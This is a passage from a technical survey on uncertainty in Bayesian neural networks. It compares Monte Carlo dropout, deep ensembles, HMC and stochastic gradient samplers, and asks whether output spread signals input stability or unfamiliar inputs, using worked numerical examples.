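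The implied posterior is an odd one. In the one-weight model, the sampled weight is $m$ with probability $q$, the keep rate, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is $w = qm$ and its variance is $q(1-q)m^2$, so the output spread is

$$s(x) = |wx| \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

The ratio of the spread to the prediction's size does not depend on the number of observations $N$. With a keep rate of 0.9, the spread is a third of the prediction's size after either ten or ten million observations.

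Osband has pressed this objection for years. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved a general version in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For any network with a fixed dropout rate, duplicating every training example leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. They call the lemma somewhat contrived, since real data don't arrive as exact copies, but it matters in practice because a learning agent that uses dropout to explore where it is uncertain can't distinguish something it has tried once from something it has tried a thousand times.

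Gal answered in *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his 2016 doctoral thesis, that the keep rate should be learned by maximising the ELBO. He proved that, for linear regression, the best keep rate then approaches 1 as data accumulate, so the spread shrinks to zero. *Concrete Dropout* (2017), by Gal, Hron and Kendall, showed how to tune the rate during ordinary training and reported better calibration.

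This reply fixes the direction of the change but not its size. If Gal's linear-regression formulas are applied to ten observations with an average of 2, the best keep rate gives a spread of about 0.0002, while the exact posterior under the same prior has a spread of 0.30. The tuned version is therefore overconfident by a factor of more than a thousand, even in a model where the right answer is easy to compute. Osband and colleagues had a related reservation, that *Concrete Dropout* gives no guarantee of how fast the approximation improves or how far it is from exact inference.

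In Gal's experiments with deep networks, however, the dropout rate alone didn't set the spread. In *Uncertainty Quality*, another chapter of the thesis, networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 ended training with almost the same uncertainty, presumably because the weights had adapted to the rate. But this adaptation doesn't make the spread respond to the amount of data, because the weights in Osband's lemma are trained too.

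The Bayesian derivation of dropout also has a technical gap. Dropout gives a positive probability to a weight being exactly zero, but a normal prior gives any single value zero probability, so the KL term is infinite. Gal avoids this by replacing the two exact values a weight can take with very narrow normal distributions, and acknowledges that the bound becomes looser as they narrow. He also found that a higher ELBO went with better test predictions at some assumed noise levels but not at others.

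### Deep ensembles

The networks in a deep ensemble share one architecture but start training from different random weights. Their final weights serve as the weight samples. An ensemble of $M$ networks requires $M$ trainings and $M$ predictions, so the method works for any network that one has enough compute to train $M$ times.

Ensembling assumes that the variation between training runs resembles the variation in the posterior. This assumption fails in the one-weight model, where the loss has a single minimum at $\bar{y}$, so every run ends there and the spread is zero even for $N = 1$. Large networks have many good solutions, and an ensemble's spread comes from training runs that end at different ones.

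Osband and colleagues address this problem by training each network on outcomes with fresh random noise added, and by adding to its output a fixed random function that stands in for a draw from the prior. In the one-weight model, the noise shifts each run's solution by a random amount with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is the exact spread. They prove that the method samples from the exact posterior for linear models with normal noise. For deep networks, they say only that it passes a sanity check.

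The table shows the spread at $x = 1$ if the outcomes average 2. (Dropout training sets $m = 2$ in this case, so the mean weight is 1.8.)

| Method | 100 observations | 10,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| HMC, if run long enough | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, keep rate 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
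| Deep ensemble | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble trained on noisy outcomes | 0.1 | 0.01 |

### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

Researchers have disagreed about whether ensembles are Bayesian since ensembles began to outperform methods with a stronger Bayesian justification. Critics argue that adding members never makes an ensemble converge to the posterior, because each member is at a minimum of the loss, while the posterior also covers the weights around it. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) concludes for this reason that ensembles are not Bayesian in the classical sense, and *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026) reports that they are "hardly accepted as a Bayesian method".

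Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) argue in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* that deep ensembles do perform Bayesian inference, with a prior learned from the data instead of fixed beforehand (*empirical Bayes*). They prove that if the prior can take any form, the best choice puts all its probability on weight settings that fit the training data as well as possible. These settings all have the same likelihood, so by Bayes' rule the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble whose members all fit the data perfectly is then an exact posterior.

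The proof is sound but does little to justify the spread. A single trained network meets the same two conditions with zero spread, and so does the ensemble in the one-weight model after one observation. Being Bayesian in this sense therefore doesn't guarantee that a method's spread is the right size.

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, derive both approaches from one optimisation problem over probability distributions. They also design ensembles whose members interact and do converge to a well-defined optimum. According to *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, such ensembles do not outperform plain ones in practice, possibly because large networks have so many solutions that a plain ensemble can always find new ones. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) relates ensembles to the *bootstrap*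 instead of interpreting them as Bayesian. The bootstrap measures how much an estimate would vary if one had collected different data.

The measured spread depends on which part of the variation a method covers. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) distinguishes the variance between distant valleys of the loss surface, which ensembles capture, from the variance within one valley, which is captured by methods that stay near a single solution. By the law of total variance, these two variances add up to the total. If outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3 between valleys and 0.4 within them, the full standard deviation is 0.5, but each kind of method measures only its own part.

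*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) compared ensembles with IVON, a variational method that samples weights from a single low-loss region, on networks that make predictions for whole tables of data at once. Ensembles improved the log probability of the correct answers by 1.7–3.1% over their average member. IVON improved it by 0.2–2.5% over its own mean weights, and its gain shrank as the networks grew.

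### Uncertainty between clusters of data

Suppose the training inputs form two clusters with a gap between them. Many functions can fit both clusters but differ in the gap, so the spread under the exact posterior should be larger there. For some simple networks, dropout can't produce this larger spread, however one trains the network.

Take a network with one input, one hidden layer and dropout on the hidden units. The standard unit, called a ReLU, outputs its weighted sum if this is positive and zero otherwise. Each hidden unit $i$ is on or off independently of the others, so their variances add:

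$$s(x)^2 = q(1-q) \sum_i v_i^2 \, \max(0,\, a_i x + b_i)^2,$$

where $a_i$, $b_i$ and $v_i$ are the unit's input weight, bias and output weight. Every term is a convex function of $x$, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. A sum of convex functions is convex too. The variance in the gap therefore can't exceed the larger of its values at the two clusters, even though the gap contains no data. Mean-field normal distributions face a similar limit in networks with one hidden layer, where there are simple cases that none of them can represent.

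Farquhar, Smith and Gal argue in *Liberty or Depth* (2020) that deep networks don't need complicated approximations to the posterior, because depth can create correlations that the individual weights lack. In two consecutive linear layers, the effect of input 1 on the output is $\sum_k v_k u_{k1}$ and that of input 2 is $\sum_k v_k u_{k2}$. Both sums contain the same $v_k$, so the two effects can be correlated even if all the weights are independent. In principle, a deeper mean-field network could therefore handle the two thermometers.

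Training may not find the right spread even when a deep network can represent it. In *Uncertainty Quality*, Gal removed segments from a record of solar irradiance and trained a dropout network with five hidden layers on the rest. The spread widened over the missing segments, but he notes that it was still much too small, and much smaller than that of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that allows exact inference. He presents the result as a warning about variational methods in general.

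### How close do cheap methods come to HMC?

Izmailov and colleagues used their HMC samples as a reference for the methods that need less computation. On CIFAR-10 test images, they measured how often each method chose the same class as HMC and how far its class probabilities were from HMC's. They measured this distance as total variation, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for completely different ones.

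| Method | Accuracy | Same class as HMC | Distance from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Single ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Best stochastic gradient sampler | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |

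The ensemble came closer to HMC than mean-field inference did, although it is less clearly Bayesian. Both were more confident than HMC. The comparison covers only the average prediction, so it tells us less about the output spread. As the two-class example in the previous section showed, two sets of samples can have the same average and completely different spreads. A method that is close to HMC is also not necessarily robust, since HMC did worst on corrupted images.

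### Sampling larger networks

*Stochastic gradient* samplers estimate the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step, as ordinary training does. The simplest is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh proposed in 2011:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{2}\, \hat{g}(w_t) + \sqrt{\eta}\; \xi_t.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\hat{g}$ is the estimated gradient of the log posterior, and $\xi_t$ is standard normal noise, which keeps the weights from settling at a peak of the posterior. These samplers omit HMC's acceptance test, and the choice of batches adds more noise, so their samples are biased.

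*Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias on ten-dimensional distributions with known answers, using the average squared value of each coordinate, which is closely related to its variance. In one test with strongly uneven, correlated noise, the squared bias was 0.189 for SGLD and 0.0001 for a sampler that used exact gradients. The paper's own method uses the noise from the batches instead of adding more, and rescales the gradients so that this noise is about equally strong in every direction. Its squared bias was 0.055.

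They then added a rule that rejects steps with unusually large energy errors and tested the sampler on image classifiers, starting from trained networks. With 11.2 million weights, the sampler gave the correct CIFAR-10 class an average log probability of −0.260, compared with −0.303 for a deep ensemble. Cyclical SGLD, an older sampler, did slightly better, at −0.258. With 22 million weights and a different set of photographs, the new sampler scored highest, at −0.771, compared with −0.986 for the ensemble.

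Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, conclude that sampling is ready to replace the optimisation-based approximations. They develop such samplers, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the sampling runs they list are far larger than HMC can handle. One group sampled all 73 million weights of an image classifier, and another sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights in a Llama 3 language model. From a good starting point, sampling now takes about as long as the initial training. Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee convergence at this scale.

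Prediction is now the bottleneck, and Sommer and Rügamer estimate that a modern sampled network can take up to 1,000 times as long to run as an ordinary one, even when ten processor cores share the weight samples. They propose compressing many samples into a few informative ones. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, avoids sampling at prediction time by passing a mean and a variance through each layer in a single run. This is several orders of magnitude faster on small devices but assumes that every intermediate value is normally distributed.

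Thiagarajan and colleagues first fit the whole network with variational inference, then run HMC on only the weights that most affect the output's variance, holding the rest at their means. This works for networks with up to hundreds of thousands of weights. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) uses samplers that move in continuous time and suit priors under which many weights are exactly zero.

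### How the prior changes the spread

Even a perfect sampler gives a spread that depends on the prior. If the weight in the one-weight model has a normal prior with standard deviation $\alpha$, the exact spread at $x = 1$ becomes

$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N + 1/\alpha^2}}.$$

A prior with standard deviation $\alpha$ counts as $1/\alpha^2$ extra observations. The two priors from the *probly* benchmark have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.05, so they count as 4 and 400 observations. With 100 real observations, the spread is 0.098 under the wider prior and 0.045 under the narrower one. With no observations, the spread is $\alpha$. The prior therefore matters most for weights that the data hardly constrain, and those weights may determine the output on unusual inputs.

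The prior's standard deviation affects the output spread more in deeper networks. Gal drew random functions from the prior of a ReLU network with four hidden layers of 4,096 units each. The outputs reached about ten million with a prior standard deviation of 1, and about a hundred with 0.1. The network has five layers of weights, so making every weight ten times smaller shrinks the output by a factor of $10^5$.

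Izmailov and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depends on the prior's width, as long as it isn't too narrow. But their explanation suggests that the spread can still be large. A wide prior favours networks that make very confident predictions, and the average of those predictions can be well calibrated even if each network is overconfident. For some test images, the probability of the correct class switched between near 1 and near 0 across HMC's samples.

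### Cold posteriors

In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian networks predict better if one deliberately makes the posterior too narrow. They raised it to a power,

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\big)^{1/T},$$

where the *temperature* $T$ is 1 for the ordinary posterior. Temperatures below 1 give a *cold posterior*, which concentrates on the best-fitting weights. At $T = 1$, their networks did worse than a single network with ordinary training. If the exact posterior predicts badly, there is little reason to trust its spread, and Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the usual normal priors were to blame.

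Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect to *data augmentation*, which adds shifted or mirrored copies of the training images. When they switched augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' own code, the effect disappeared. In their HMC runs on film reviews, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy of the temperatures they tried. One plausible reason for augmentation's role is that augmented images carry some extra information that the likelihood doesn't include, which would partly justify a narrower posterior.

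Sommer and Rügamer also attribute much of the effect to the choice of likelihood in classification. The standard likelihood can allow for more label noise than a carefully checked dataset contains, which makes the posterior too wide. On either explanation, the problem comes from how the data are modeled rather than from Bayes' rule.

The temperature also changes the spread directly. In the one-weight model with a flat prior, the spread is $\sqrt{T/N}$, so lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.01 makes it ten times smaller without any new data. A user who tunes the temperature for accuracy therefore has to recalibrate any threshold on the spread.

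## Does a small spread mean that the output is stable when the input changes?

A small spread does not generally mean that the output is stable when the input changes. The spread comes from varying the weights while the input stays fixed. In linear regression, it is independent of how sensitive the output is to the input. In deep networks the two are related, but a small spread is evidence of stability only if one also knows how wide the posterior is.

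### Two derivatives of the same function

For small changes, a network's output responds approximately linearly. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DSP-Reg*, a method for training networks that work on several kinds of images, write the effects of both changes in one formula. If the input changes by $d$ and the weights by $\delta$, then

$$f(x + d;\, w + \delta) - f(x; w) \approx J_x\, d + J_w\, \delta.$$

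For a network with one output, $J_x$ is a row containing the output's derivative with respect to each input, and $J_w$ is a much longer row containing the output's derivative with respect to each weight.

For the output spread, $d = 0$. Let $S$ be the posterior covariance matrix, which has each weight's variance on its diagonal and the covariances between weights elsewhere. The variance of $J_w \delta$ over the posterior is then

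$$s(x)^2 \approx J_w\, S\, J_w^\top,$$

where $\top$ turns a row into a column. With $S = A^{-1}$, this is the formula for the Laplace approximation in the previous section.

For input robustness, the weights stay fixed and the output changes by $J_x d$. If an attacker may change each input by up to $\epsilon$, the largest possible change is

$$\max_d |J_x\, d| = \epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

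This expression doesn't contain $S$. A posterior can become narrower or wider around the same average weights without changing $J_x$ at those weights. Both formulas are accurate only for small changes, and a network can respond much more strongly to slightly larger ones.

### An example with one weight

In the model $f(x; w) = wx$, the derivative with respect to the weight is $x$ and the derivative with respect to the input is $w$. At $x = 1$, the spread is therefore the posterior standard deviation of $w$, and the slope of the predictive mean is the posterior mean of $w$. The table shows the effect of moving $x$ from 1 to 1.3.

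| Mean of $w$ | Standard deviation of $w$ | Output spread at $x = 1$ | Change in predictive mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The spread can be small or large whether or not the output is stable. In the top row, the prediction moves by 300 times the spread. In the row below it, the spread is 100 times as large, but the prediction hardly moves. In that case, the individual sampled networks are less stable than their average because their slopes differ and partly cancel. A typical sampled network's output changes by $0.3 \times \sqrt{0.1^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.30$, still only a tenth of the change in the top row.

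Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, start from an observation that explains the mismatch. In a linear model, a change of input has the same effect as a change of weight:

$$w(x + d) = \left(w + \frac{wd}{x}\right)x.$$

Moving $x$ from 1 to 1.3 has the same effect on the output as changing $w$ from 10 to 13. With a posterior standard deviation of 0.01, a weight of 13 is 300 standard deviations from the mean, so no weight sample will come near it. For the posterior with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1, the equivalent weight is 0.13, which is only 0.03 standard deviations from the mean. Sampling weights shows how the output responds to weight changes that are likely under the posterior, but an input change can be equivalent to a far larger weight change.

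More data can make the spread a worse guide to stability. Further observations would reduce the spread, but if the true slope is 10, the network will correctly keep predicting a slope of 10. If a sensor then reads 1.3 when the true value is 1, the prediction will be off by 3, and the small spread won't reflect that error.

### Why the training labels don't affect the spread in linear regression

The result extends to linear regression with any number of inputs. Let $f(x; w) = w^\top x$, and let the noise have a known variance $\sigma^2$. The prior on $w$ is normal with mean zero and precision matrix $\Lambda_0$ (a precision matrix is the inverse of a covariance matrix). The matrix $X$ holds the training inputs, one per row, and $y$ is the column of training labels, which here means the observed outcomes. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and taking logarithms gives

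$$\log p(w \mid D) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^\top \Big(\Lambda_0 + \frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2}\Big) w + \frac{w^\top X^\top y}{\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

This is the logarithm of a normal distribution. The quadratic term determines its covariance, and the linear term shifts its mean. With $\Lambda = \Lambda_0 + X^\top X / \sigma^2$, the posterior has covariance $\Lambda^{-1}$ and mean $m = \Lambda^{-1} X^\top y / \sigma^2$. It follows that

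$$s(x) = \sqrt{x^\top \Lambda^{-1} x}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mu(x)}{\partial x} = m.$$

The labels appear in $m$ but not in $\Lambda$. If the columns of $X$ are linearly independent, $X^\top y$ can take any value, and so can $m$. One can therefore find labels that produce any chosen gradient without changing the spread at any input.

Suppose a Bayesian linear model is trained on the inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with label noise of standard deviation 0.5 and a prior standard deviation of 10 for both the intercept and the slope. The spread at $x = 1$ is 0.27, whatever the labels. If all five labels are 3, the fitted line is flat, and an input error of 0.1 does not change the prediction. If the labels are −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40, the slope is 20, and the same input error changes the prediction by 2, about seven times the spread.

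In practice, people usually have to estimate the noise from the residuals, the differences between the labels and the fitted values. The spread then depends on the labels and grows when they are noisier, but it still doesn't depend on the slope. Under a flat prior, adding a linear function to the labels adds the same function to the fit, so the residuals don't change.

### Gaussian processes and very wide networks

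A Gaussian process puts a distribution directly on functions instead of weights. Its *kernel* $k(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs, and usually falls as they move apart. Let $K$ hold the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and $k_x$ those between the training inputs and a new input $x$. With a prior mean of zero,

$$\mu(x) = k_x^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad s(x)^2 = k(x, x) - k_x^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_x.$$

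Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The labels again affect only the mean, as *An Intuitive Tutorial to Gaussian Process Regression* (2020) points out.

Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund (2026), in *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes*, studied rules that use a Gaussian process's predictive variance to choose where to measure next. They drew 10,000 random sets of 15 training inputs in a square and found that the variance was usually highest at a corner, where there are training inputs on fewer sides. They didn't need to specify a function to learn. They conclude that, with fixed kernel settings, the variance alone can't show where a function varies most, which someone concerned about input robustness would want to know.

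People normally fit the kernel's settings to the data, however, and *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the variance then depends on the labels indirectly. A common kernel is

$$k(x, x') = a^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $a$ sets the size of the function's variation and $\ell$ the distance over which it varies. If both the labels and the noise become ten times as large, the best-fitting $a$ becomes ten times as large, and so does the spread. Labels that fluctuate over short distances lead to a smaller $\ell$, so the spread increases faster away from the training inputs. Steeper functions therefore do tend to have larger spreads. But $a$ and $\ell$ apply to the whole input space, so the spread still can't distinguish a steep region from a flat one.

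These results also apply to very wide Bayesian networks. Neal showed in his thesis that a network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units grows without limit. Later researchers extended this to deep networks, including convolutional networks and transformers. The architecture and the prior determine the kernel. For regression with known noise, the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network therefore has the same spread whether the function is flat or steep.

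Networks of ordinary width adapt their internal features to the labels, which changes $J_w$, so the independence is no longer exact. Some approximations also introduce a dependence. In Monte Carlo dropout, for example, the spread grows with the size of the weights.

### What changes in classification

In classification, the labels affect the width of the posterior even when the kernel or the features are fixed. With two classes and log-odds of $wx$, a training example at $x$ adds $p(1-p)x^2$ to the precision of $w$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one class. An example the classifier predicts confidently adds very little.

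Suppose there are 100 training examples, all at $x = 1$, and the prior is flat.

| Examples in class 1 | Best-fitting $w$ | Spread of log-odds | Spread of probability | Probability at $x = 1$ | Probability at $x = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 99 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

At $x = 1$, the steeper classifier has five times the spread in log-odds but only a fifth of the spread in probability. Most users read the spread on probabilities, so they would consider the steeper classifier more reliable, even though its output is the one that changes with the input.

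### How the first layer links weights and inputs

A network multiplies its inputs by the first-layer weights before it does anything else, which creates a real connection between the two kinds of sensitivity. Let $W$ be the matrix of first-layer weights, and let the column $g$ hold the derivatives of the output with respect to each entry of $Wx$. (The backpropagation algorithm computes $g$ by working back from the output.) By the chain rule,

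$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial W} = g\, x^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = W^\top g.$$

Both derivatives contain $g$, so both tend to be large when it is large. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, derive the inequality

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right\rVert \le \frac{\lVert W \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert} \left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial W} \right\rVert,$$

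where $\lVert W \rVert$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. They note that most kinds of networks have such a first layer, including transformers.

One can turn this into a statement about the output spread. Suppose that the first-layer weights are independent of one another and of all other weights, as in mean-field inference, and that each has a posterior standard deviation of at least $\tau$. The first layer alone then contributes a spread of at least $\tau \lVert g \rVert \lVert x \rVert$, so to first order

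$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right\rVert \le \frac{\lVert W \rVert\, s(x)}{\tau\, \lVert x \rVert}.$$

Under these conditions, a small spread limits how fast the output can change with the input. For an image of length 10 (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) with $\lVert W \rVert = 2$, $\tau = 0.05$ and $s = 0.1$, the gradient is at most 0.4, so a change of length 0.5 moves the output by at most about 0.2. But if $\tau$ is 0.005, the same spread allows a gradient as large as 4.

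The relevant quantity is therefore the ratio $s/\tau$ of the output spread to the posterior width of the weights. A small spread is good evidence of input stability when it arises because the network responds weakly to its weights, but not when it arises because the data have determined the weights precisely. Correlations between weights weaken the bound further, because the posterior can be narrow in the combination of weights that affects the output and wide in all others.

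The bound also works in only one direction, so a large spread doesn't imply that the output is sensitive to the input. Suppose a network has two hidden units that each compute $\max(0, 3x)$, and its output is the first minus the second. The output is zero for every $x$, so changing the input doesn't affect it. But if the two first-layer weights vary independently with standard deviation $\tau$, the spread at a positive $x$ is $\sqrt{2}\,\tau x$.

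Ma and Ying compared the average size of the weight gradient with that of the input gradient over the training examples. They used a fully connected network trained on pictures of clothing and an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, training many copies of each with different learning rates and batch sizes. The two averages correlated strongly, and training with large learning rates and small batches tended to make both smaller. Networks with small weight gradients therefore tend to have small input gradients. However, people use the spread to compare inputs within one network, and this result doesn't show that the inputs with the smallest spread are the most stable.

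### Equal input stability with different weight stability

In *Input and Weight Space Smoothing for Semi-supervised Learning*, Cicek and Soatto (2018) tested whether a network that is stable when its input changes is also stable when its weights change. They trained three networks to separate two interlocking half-moons of points in the plane. Each network had four hidden layers, with 1,000, 2,500 or 10,000 units per layer. The training method penalised any change in the prediction under the small input shift that altered it most.

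All three networks ended with the same decision boundary and almost identical output probabilities, so they were equally robust to input changes. Cicek and Soatto then moved the weights in steps that increased the training loss. Larger networks took more steps before the loss rose noticeably. The number of steps is a rough measure, since steps can differ in length, and these were ordinary networks without a posterior. Still, the experiment shows that networks equally robust to input changes can differ in their robustness to weight changes.

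A network with two weights shows the same thing exactly. Let $f(x) = v \max(0, ux)$. With $u = v = 1$, the output is $x$ for every positive input. With $u = 10$ and $v = 0.1$, it is also $x$. If each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01, however, the linearised spread at $x = 1$ is

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{u^2 + v^2},$$

which is 0.014 for the first setting and 0.100 for the second. A posterior fitted to the data would offset some of this difference by giving the more sensitive weight a smaller standard deviation.

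In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) treat stability under weight changes as a separate problem from stability under input changes, with its own bounds. They show that if every weight in the final layer changes by at most $\epsilon$, the gap between two classes' scores changes by at most $2\epsilon \lVert z \rVert_1$, where $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute outputs of the last hidden layer. This bound depends on how large those outputs are at a particular input, but not on how quickly they change as the input changes.

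The two problems also differ in computational difficulty. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) considers networks whose units only compute weighted sums. For these, an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether any input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. If the weights are uncertain instead, the check is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, because weights in successive layers multiply each other. This is true even if each weight can vary only within a tiny range.

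### Do flat minima make networks more robust?

A minimum of the loss is *flat* if small changes to the weights hardly increase the loss. Ma and Ying's inequality implies that flat minima limit the average input gradient over the training examples, at least for networks that fit those examples exactly. Researchers have also tested whether flatness protects against attacks.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, compared many variants of adversarial training, or training on attacked images. They moved each network's weights in ten random directions and measured how much the loss on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose. This measure of flatness correlated at 0.85 with the networks' loss on attacked images, but the correlation fell to 0.54 when they used the most damaging directions they could find. There were clear exceptions. One of the flattest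 networks, with an average rise of 0.28, failed on 58.6% of attacked images, while another with a rise of 0.32, trained with additional unlabelled images, failed on only 48.9%.

This measure of flatness requires attacking the images first. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Supplementary Material for Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, also measured flatness on ordinary images, where its correlation with the loss under attack was only 0.27. That accounts for about 7% of the variation between networks, compared with 72% for the correlation of 0.85 on attacked images. The figure for ordinary images is more relevant to the output spread, because users compute the spread on whatever input they have, without attacking it.

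Walter and colleagues measured the flatness of the last layer. Their formula for a single input multiplies the squared size of the last-layer weights, the squared size of the features they act on, and

$$\sum_k p_k (1 - p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The sum approaches zero when the network is very confident, so a confident prediction tends to look flat whether or not it is right.

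To vary flatness without retraining, they multiplied the last-layer weights of an image classifier by factors from 0.25 to 50. With larger factors, a weak attack increased the loss less, and for the largest factors the increase was close to zero for most images. But multiplying all the logits by the same number doesn't change which of them is highest, so the flatter network predicts the same class as the original for every image, attacked or not.

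They also followed a stronger attack step by step. The loss surface became sharper as the image approached the decision boundary, then became almost completely flat on the other side, where the network was confident in the wrong class. They concluded that flatness gives some stability close to an input but doesn't prevent adversarial examples.

Walter and colleagues derived a radius within which the loss of a flat network can't rise by more than a chosen amount. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that even this local guarantee needs a correction, because the proof omits a term. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of the individual examples cancel, but they don't have to be zero.

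Opazo's counterexample has three training examples at $x = 1$, two from class 1 and one from class 0. The best classifier gives class 1 a probability of 2/3. Moving the input to 0.99 increases the loss on a class 1 example by 0.0023, more than 210 times what the published formula allows. The problem also occurs in practice. Opazo shifted the last-layer features of five trained image classifiers by 0.1% of their length, in the direction that increases the loss fastest. The term missing from the formula was typically 10.6 times as large as the one it includes. The corrected bound includes the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, so flatness in the weights can't replace measuring how the output responds to the input.

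There is another reason why results on flat minima say little about the output spread. Flatness measures the response to weight changes of a fixed size, but the posterior is wider where the loss is flatter. Suppose that all $N$ training inputs in the one-weight model equal $c$ instead of 1, with noise of variance 1 and a flat prior. The output's derivative with respect to the weight is $c$ at those inputs, and the posterior standard deviation of the weight is $1/(c\sqrt{N})$. The spread is the product of the two:

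$$s(c) = c \times \frac{1}{c\sqrt{N}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

A smaller $c$ makes the minimum flatter but leaves the spread at the training inputs exactly the same.

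## Does the spread grow on unfamiliar inputs?

The output spread often grows on unfamiliar inputs, but not reliably enough to detect them on its own. In a large benchmark from 2026, a Bayesian network was no better at recognising unfamiliar images than a single network, which has no spread, while ensembles did somewhat better. Approximate inference is partly responsible. The prior also matters, because it largely determines the posterior's predictions where there are no data.

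### Why the spread should grow away from the data

In linear regression, the growth follows from the formula for the spread. The model in the previous section with training inputs from −2 to 2 has a spread of 0.27 at $x = 1$ and 1.60 at $x = 10$. A small error in the slope barely changes predictions near the data, but its effect grows with distance.

Classifiers especially need the spread to grow on unfamiliar inputs, because ordinary classifiers become more confident far from the training data. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each. As an input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, it eventually enters a region it never leaves, where the logits usually grow in proportion to the distance. The highest class probability then approaches 1.

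Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that a normal posterior over the weights prevents this, even if it covers only the last layer. The argument is short for two classes. Let the log-odds be $w^\top \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ holds the outputs of the last hidden layer. At a large distance $t$ from the origin, $\phi(x)$ is approximately $t u$ for some fixed vector $u$. Over the posterior, the log-odds then have mean $tm$ and standard deviation $tv$, where $m$ is the mean of $w^\top u$ and $v$ its standard deviation. Both grow at the same rate. When $t$ is very large, almost every weight sample gives a probability near 0 or 1, and the predictive mean approaches the share of samples with positive log-odds:

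$$\bar{p} \;\to\; P(w^\top u > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{v}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. (Kristiadi and colleagues use a common approximation to the average, which gives a slightly different limit.)

If $m/v = 1$, the limit is 0.84 and the spread of the probabilities is 0.37, which is a clear warning. If $m/v = 4$, the limit is 0.99997 and the spread is only 0.006, so the network is almost as overconfident as an ordinary one, however far the input is from the data. More training data usually reduce $v$, which moves the limit towards 1.

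The theorem also helps little in predicting the spread on unfamiliar photographs, because pixel values are bounded and an image can't be arbitrarily far from the origin. A photograph of an animal absent from the training data may be no further from the origin than the training images, so whether the spread rises on such photographs has to be tested experimentally.

### Early tests on corrupted and foreign images

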